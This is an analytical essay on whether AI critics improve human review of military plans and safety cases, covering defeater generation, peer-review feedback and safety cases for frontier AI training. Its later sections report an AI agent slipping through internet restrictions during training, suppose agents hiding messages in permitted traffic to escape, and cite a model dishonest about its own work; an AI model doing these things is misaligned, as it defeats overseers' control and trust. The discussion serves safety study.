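Suppose the ranking system shows the best option in 90% of decisions, and the staff choose it 70% of the time when they see it. They would then choose the best option in 63% of all decisions. If a reviewer raised the staff's rate from 70% to 80%, the total would rise to 72%. Even a perfect reviewer could not raise the total above 90% if it considered only the options on the list.

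A reviewer with access to the original data could do better. Talbert describes a training exercise in which an AI system monitoring hotel cameras failed to recognise a man who had lowered his head and put on a simple disguise, and gave that camera's video a low priority. After another sensor suggested that the man had left, an analyst went back through the video and recognised his walk. The analyst could correct the mistake because the video still existed and the other sensor had prompted a second look.

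The same approach could work for plans if the reviewer received the data and the rejected options as well as the final choice. The reviewer should preferably use different data or a different model from the filtering system, or it may reject the ford for the same reason. The Weasel experiment also suggests saving the staff's own list as a safeguard and alerting them if an option on it disappears after they see the AI's suggestions.

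Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that people carefully review every target an AI system generates, at each stage of the targeting process. Such a review might catch a wrong target, but it can't identify a target the system missed.

### Challenging the staff's consensus

Filtering is a reason not to rely on review alone, but staffs also overlook options when they work without AI. While designing Weasel, Hayes and colleagues watched military analysts in laboratory studies and training exercises. Even experts sometimes missed relevant enemy options. Some became fixed on unstated assumptions and forgot to question them when the situation changed.

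An AI critic could help here by asking the brigade's staff what would happen if the enemy's reserve were 40 minutes away instead of two hours, when nobody else wanted to reopen the question. Irandoust describes some critics that prompt designers to consider alternatives and others that point out contradictions. Either kind could challenge a consensus without having to produce a better plan.

There is less evidence that such challenges improve decisions. In the group experiment on reoffending, an AI devil's advocate that argued against the majority had no significant effect on accuracy. An AI critic might also be too agreeable. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that a sycophantic system could play down the expected harm to civilians when an accurate estimate would complicate the mission.

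Talbert makes several proposals for protecting human judgement, without reporting tests of them:

- **Require alternatives.** Military doctrine would specify when a system has to show competing explanations, other targets or its uncertainty. This is the only one of these proposals that deals directly with filtering.
- **Separate finding from approving.** The person who finds a target with AI would not be the one who authorises the strike. This may help if the second person examines the evidence independently, but in the flight simulator research, crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone.
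- **Hide the AI's confidence at first.** Analysts would see the recommendation, record a judgement, and only then see how confident the system was. They would still be getting the AI's advice first.
- **Ask for a reason.** Before authorising a strike, the commander would explain in one sentence why the target meets the criteria. The explanation would also give an AI critic something to examine, though under pressure officers might learn to write the same sentence every time.

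Training exercises could test these proposals because the organisers know where the enemy units are. The organisers could plant decoys and remove good options from some of the AI's lists, then compare staffs that receive an AI's plan, criticism of their own plan, or no AI help.

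## Could AI review improve decisions on safety cases?

AI review could help people find weaknesses in a safety case, but no published experiment appears to have tested whether it improves their decisions. In an early test, a language model generated most of the doubts that human analysts had already recorded, but it had trouble with doubts about unstated assumptions. The closest field evidence comes from scientific peer review, where AI comments led reviewers to write more detailed reviews without clearly changing which papers a conference accepted.

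### A small safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The system's makers or operators usually write it, and an assessor, who may work for a regulator, decides whether to accept it.

*CoDefeater* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2024) uses part of a safety case for a small drone, including the claim that the drone has enough battery charge to complete its mission. Suppose the evidence is that the battery monitor shows 80% before take-off and that test flights of the same length used 50%. The inference is that a battery with more charge than the test flights used will last for this flight too.

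A defeater is a specific reason to doubt part of this argument. For example, the battery monitor may be inaccurate, which would undermine the evidence. A strong headwind would undermine the inference, because the drone would use more power than it did in the tests. The authors could answer the first doubt by calibrating the monitor and adding the result to the case. If they can't answer a serious doubt, the assessor should reject the claim or ask for a more limited one, such as a shorter mission.

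Real safety cases are much larger. One for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, has 506 claims, pieces of evidence and other elements. An assessor can't examine all of them equally closely, and a single false claim can make the system unsafe.

### Why people may favour approval

People who write a safety case usually want the system to go ahead, and they may look mainly for evidence that it should. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a team at the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

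The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated the accident for the government, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) that a careful safety case would have revealed the risk of fire and prevented the loss of the aircraft. He explained that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years (quoted in Aerossurance, *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*). They treated the safety case as paperwork, and an adviser from a separate company did not prevent this.

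In a later speech, *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017), Haddon-Cave also criticised the length and obscure language of military safety cases, the lack of input from equipment operators, and audits that checked only whether staff had followed the process. In his review, he had proposed calling the documents "Risk Cases", a name that would prompt writers to look for danger instead of arguing that there was none.

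Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has made a similar criticism. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias, the habit of seeking evidence for a conclusion one has already reached, among the problems she identifies. Assessors may share this bias. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Andrew Rae summarised her view that regulators come to share the mindset of the people presenting the evidence instead of challenging them. Peter Ladkin asked in reply why the engineers who check civil aircraft designs aren't badly affected by the same bias. Neither offered measurements. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some common objections to safety cases, such as the claim that they are written only at the end of development, but consider the risk of confirmation bias credible.

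Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby responded to such concerns in 2020 with an approach called Assurance 2.0. They would keep safety cases but require authors to search for defeaters and deal with any they find. Their standard is indefeasibility, meaning the search has been thorough enough that no credible new information should overturn the conclusion.

Recording doubts about a safety case, and the answers to them, gives assessors something to examine that the usual one-sided argument does not. But the people writing the case still choose which doubts to raise and when to stop looking. The team that wrote the Nimrod safety case could have listed and answered dozens of minor doubts without ever asking whether 30 years of flying showed that the aircraft was safe. The long record of answered doubts might then have made the case more convincing.

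### Searching for defeaters with a language model

A language model can do part of this search. An analyst gives it a claim, perhaps with the supporting evidence and technical documents, and asks what could make the claim false. She discards suggestions that don't apply, investigates the rest, and revises the case or asks for more tests. She can then repeat the search on the revised case.

Gohar and colleagues tested the first step with GPT-3.5. They gave it claims one at a time from the drone case and an existing case for the Large Hadron Collider's protection system, with no further information about either case. Human analysts had recorded 123 defeaters for these claims. The model's answers fully matched more than half of them and partly matched more than a third. It missed 17, or about 14%.

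This result measures how well the model reproduced doubts that people had already thought of. A critic is most valuable when it finds doubts they missed. The model also suggested five reasonable new defeaters for the drone, including that the drone might use extra power dodging interference such as bird attacks, which do happen. Other suggestions were repetitive or far-fetched, including budget constraints. The researchers did not report how many, so we don't know how many poor suggestions an analyst would have to read for each useful one.

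The model was especially poor at raising doubts about unstated assumptions. One claim about the collider relied on equipment that monitored for the loss of a 10 MHz signal. Human analysts asked whether this was the right signal to monitor, since another signal at a similar frequency might be mistaken for it, but the model did not raise this doubt. A critic with this weakness might also have failed to challenge the Nimrod team's belief that a long flying record meant the aircraft was safe.

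GPT-3.5 is now very old, and a newer model with access to the technical documents would probably do better. More recent research has focused on judging the suggestions. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) reanalysed ratings of 171 AI-generated defeaters from an earlier study. Two safety experts had scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on whether it clearly stated what the flaw was, where it was and why it mattered.

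The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

| Part of the defeater | Car's adaptive cruise control | Large Hadron Collider |
|---|---|---|
| What the flaw is | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Where it is | 0.44 | 0.33 |
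| Why it matters | −0.02 | 0.15 |

In the cruise-control case, the two experts gave the same score to the reasons for 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56%, when chance alone would have produced about 57%. The low kappa makes their disagreement look worse than it was, because both gave most reasons the top score and almost none a zero. They mostly disagreed about whether a reason was specific or generic. Even so, if two experts can't agree on how good a defeater is, one assessor's dismissal of it is weak evidence that the defeater was wrong.

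Rohlinger and colleagues trained software to predict the experts' scores, using the defeaters on which the two experts had agreed. Its average F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.84. But a high predicted score doesn't establish that the flaw exists, because a specific and well-reasoned defeater can still be false. Software that filters out low-scoring defeaters could also remove a vague but important warning.

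*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) used language models to estimate how likely each defeater (a reason to doubt the argument) was in a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. The models rated all but one as highly likely, and their estimates varied little when the procedure was repeated. If the estimates are roughly right, this consistency makes them useful for deciding which doubts to investigate first, but a model can also repeat the same mistake consistently.

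None of these studies counts how many real defeaters a recent model finds, how many it misses and how many false ones it reports. They also don't compare assessors who have an AI's critique with assessors who don't. This lack of testing is an old problem in the field. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reports that researchers who propose ways to calculate confidence in a safety case usually illustrate them with a plausible example instead of running a controlled experiment.

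### AI comments on peer reviews

Like safety assessors, peer reviewers read a technical document whose authors want approval, look for weaknesses and recommend a decision. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) tested AI feedback on peer reviews at ICLR 2025, a large AI conference.

The conference received 44,831 reviews of 11,553 papers. The researchers randomly divided the papers into three groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews were eligible for feedback. An hour after a reviewer submitted an eligible review, a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 read it together with the paper and posted private comments. The reviewer could revise the review or ignore the comments.

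The system checked reviews for vague criticism, unprofessional remarks and questions that the paper already answered. Two copies of the model wrote comments, a third merged them, a fourth removed inaccurate or petty ones, and a fifth formatted the result. Automated tests then blocked any feedback that was unconstructive or only repeated the review. The system gave feedback on 18,946 reviews, usually three or four comments each.

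Reviewers revised 26.6% of these reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Of the reviewers who made revisions, 89% used at least one of the AI's comments. The revised reviews were 80 words longer on average.

Two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. However, Thakkar and colleagues chose these 100 from reviews whose writers had adopted more than 60% of the AI's comments, and did not compare them with revisions that people in the control group had made without AI. The revised reviews were also longer, which may have influenced the judges. The paper cites research showing that length biases people who evaluate reviews.

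Feedback had little effect on decisions. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of papers with none, a difference that was not statistically significant. Nobody knows which papers deserved acceptance, so even a clear difference would not have shown whether the decisions were better.

The study doesn't measure automation bias either, which would have required identifying wrong comments and counting how often reviewers followed them. The researchers instead tried to prevent wrong comments from reaching reviewers. In one example, a reviewer had complained that a paper tested its method only on image classification. The AI suggested two questions about extending the method to other tasks, and the reviewer added both to the review word for word. The questions were reasonable, but we can't tell whether the reviewer considered them or just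 pasted them in.

Most of the comments also concerned how reviewers expressed their criticism. The designers told the system not to suggest new ideas, and it rarely pointed out misunderstandings because it needed a direct quotation from the paper to prove them. If a safety assessor wrote "the testing is inadequate", a similar system could prompt her to name the missing test. This would help the safety case's authors respond, but it would not help her find a flaw she had overlooked.

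### Safety cases for AI training

AI developers have started to adopt safety cases for their own work. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an AI agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour. Ideally, the documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" because each increase in capability can bring unexpected behaviour.

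Suppose a training team claims that its agents cannot contact outside services. As evidence, the team reports that other AI models tried to escape from the same environment and failed. It infers that the agents in training won't find a route those models missed. An AI critic could object that an agent might hide messages in the kinds of traffic the network still permits. The team could then block that traffic or test whether an agent can exploit it.

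Other claims are harder to check. In *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, Joshua Clymer points out that a dangerous behaviour might be too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur once many people use the system. A critic can raise this doubt about almost any test result, and more tests of the same size won't resolve it. Clymer also warns that asking developers to argue that their system is safe could encourage motivated reasoning, much as Leveson argues for other industries.

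According to Bu Shuqing's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI issues AI training safety guidelines"), OpenAI's guidelines include a safeguard in which a second team member must look for holes in the safety case, estimate the risk separately, and write a dissent. The training team must respond, and the case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, who can each veto the training run. An AI critic could help the dissenter search hundreds of pages for gaps, but the dissenter still works for OpenAI and may share its assumptions.

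The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worries about listing individual risks, presumably because the list would omit any that nobody has thought of. An AI that generates defeaters would lengthen the list but might miss the same risks.

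By November 2026, OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its internal process, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It had also signed agreements with four outside organisations whose assessments would complement the safety cases. Six staff from one of these, Apollo Research, will spend four months testing claims such as "Training did not incentivize subversion", according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have access to training data, test results and different versions of the models, although Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

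That access matters for AI critics too. A critic that reads only the safety case can detect that the evidence doesn't support the claim, but not that someone has misreported the evidence. Similarly, the AI reviewer in the Nigerian clinics couldn't account for symptoms that the health worker had never asked about.

### When the AI finds nothing wrong

If an AI critic raises no objection to a claim, an assessor may take this as approval and stop checking, which would be an omission error if the claim is false. The danger is greater than in many of the earlier experiments, where participants only had to choose between two answers, because the assessor has to find every serious flaw.

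Suppose a safety case has five serious flaws. The assessor has a 60% chance of finding each one herself, the AI has a 70% chance, and these chances are all independent. She recognises every real flaw that the AI points out.

| How she reviews the case | Chance of finding each flaw | Chance of finding all five |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 60% | 8% |
| Checks only what the AI flags | 70% | 17% |
| Searches for herself and uses the AI's list | 88% | 53% |

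In this example, she does better checking only the AI's list than working without it, but she gives up most of the possible benefit. If the AI had only a 50% chance of finding each flaw, she would do better without it, since its list would contain all five just 3% of the time.

For each claim, the critic could list the documents it had read and the doubts it could not settle, which would help the assessor interpret cases where it raises no objection. "No defeater found" means little if the AI has seen only the claim, and more if it has also examined the test records. The assessor would still have to treat the absence of an objection as weak evidence, much like a green response in the Kenyan clinics.

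False objections create a different risk. An AI can produce a hundred objections in a minute, and authors can use another AI to answer them all. This would produce the kind of long document that Haddon-Cave complained about, and an assessor might mistake the number of answered objections for thoroughness.

### Using one model family to write and review

Rohlinger and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which GPT-4 had moderate success at writing safety cases. A company might use a language model to draft a safety case and another copy of the same model to review it. As in other kinds of review, the two copies could make the same mistakes.

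This problem gets worse if a copy of the same model drafts the safety case. If that copy removes the flaws it recognises, most of the remaining flaws will be ones that this kind of model tends to miss. The reviewing copy might normally find 70% of flaws but only 20% of these. In the earlier example, the assessor and the AI together would then have a 68% chance of finding each flaw instead of 88%, and about a 15% chance of finding all five instead of 53%. The assessor would see a review with few objections and might conclude that the case was unusually good.

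AI developers face a further difficulty if the reviewer belongs to the same family as the model under review. Mowshowitz quotes a report that GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI cancelled, was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done. If a developer used such a model to review a safety case about the model's own training, it would be relying on the honesty that the case was supposed to establish. A model from another company would avoid this circularity, but it may have learned from much of the same text and share some of the same blind spots. A practical test of a claim in the safety case, such as an attempt to break out of the training environment, gives evidence that doesn't depend on either model's opinion.

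### Recording doubts before seeing the AI's list

An AI's list of defeaters is a critique of the argument in a safety case. But if an assessor sees the list before she reads the case, it is also advice she receives before forming her own judgment. She could instead read the case and record her own doubts before opening the list.

The experiments on second opinions found no consistent advantage in answering before seeing the AI's advice, partly because people who did so also rejected good advice. That drawback should matter less for safety cases, because an assessor can investigate both her own doubts and the AI's, whereas a radiologist must choose between two grades. An assessor who records her doubts first could therefore preserve ideas that the AI would have missed, without having to reject any of its suggestions.

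Seeing the AI's list first might direct an assessor's attention to the kinds of flaw that the model finds easily. If she spends the morning checking whether sensors are accurate, she may not ask whether they measure the right thing. But the list could save her hours of work on obvious problems, and when time is short, she might use those hours better on the claims that matter most. It could also teach an inexperienced assessor what to look for.

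Recording doubts first doesn't guarantee that she will keep them. In the Weasel experiment, people with military experience seem to have dropped options from their own lists after seeing a computer's list that omitted them. The software should therefore save her original list and ask for a reason before she closes any doubt on it, including those the AI didn't raise. She must also decide whether to accept the whole case, and an AI's overall verdict could sway her, as it did people in the earlier experiments. A critic that lists specific doubts without recommending approval or rejection would at least leave that judgement to her.

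Researchers could compare the two orders by giving assessors a mix of sound safety cases and ones with known flaws, and planting a few false defeaters in the AI's list. One group would work without AI, and all groups would have the same total time. The researchers would count the false defeaters that assessors accepted, the unlisted flaws they missed, the unsafe cases they approved and the sound ones they rejected.
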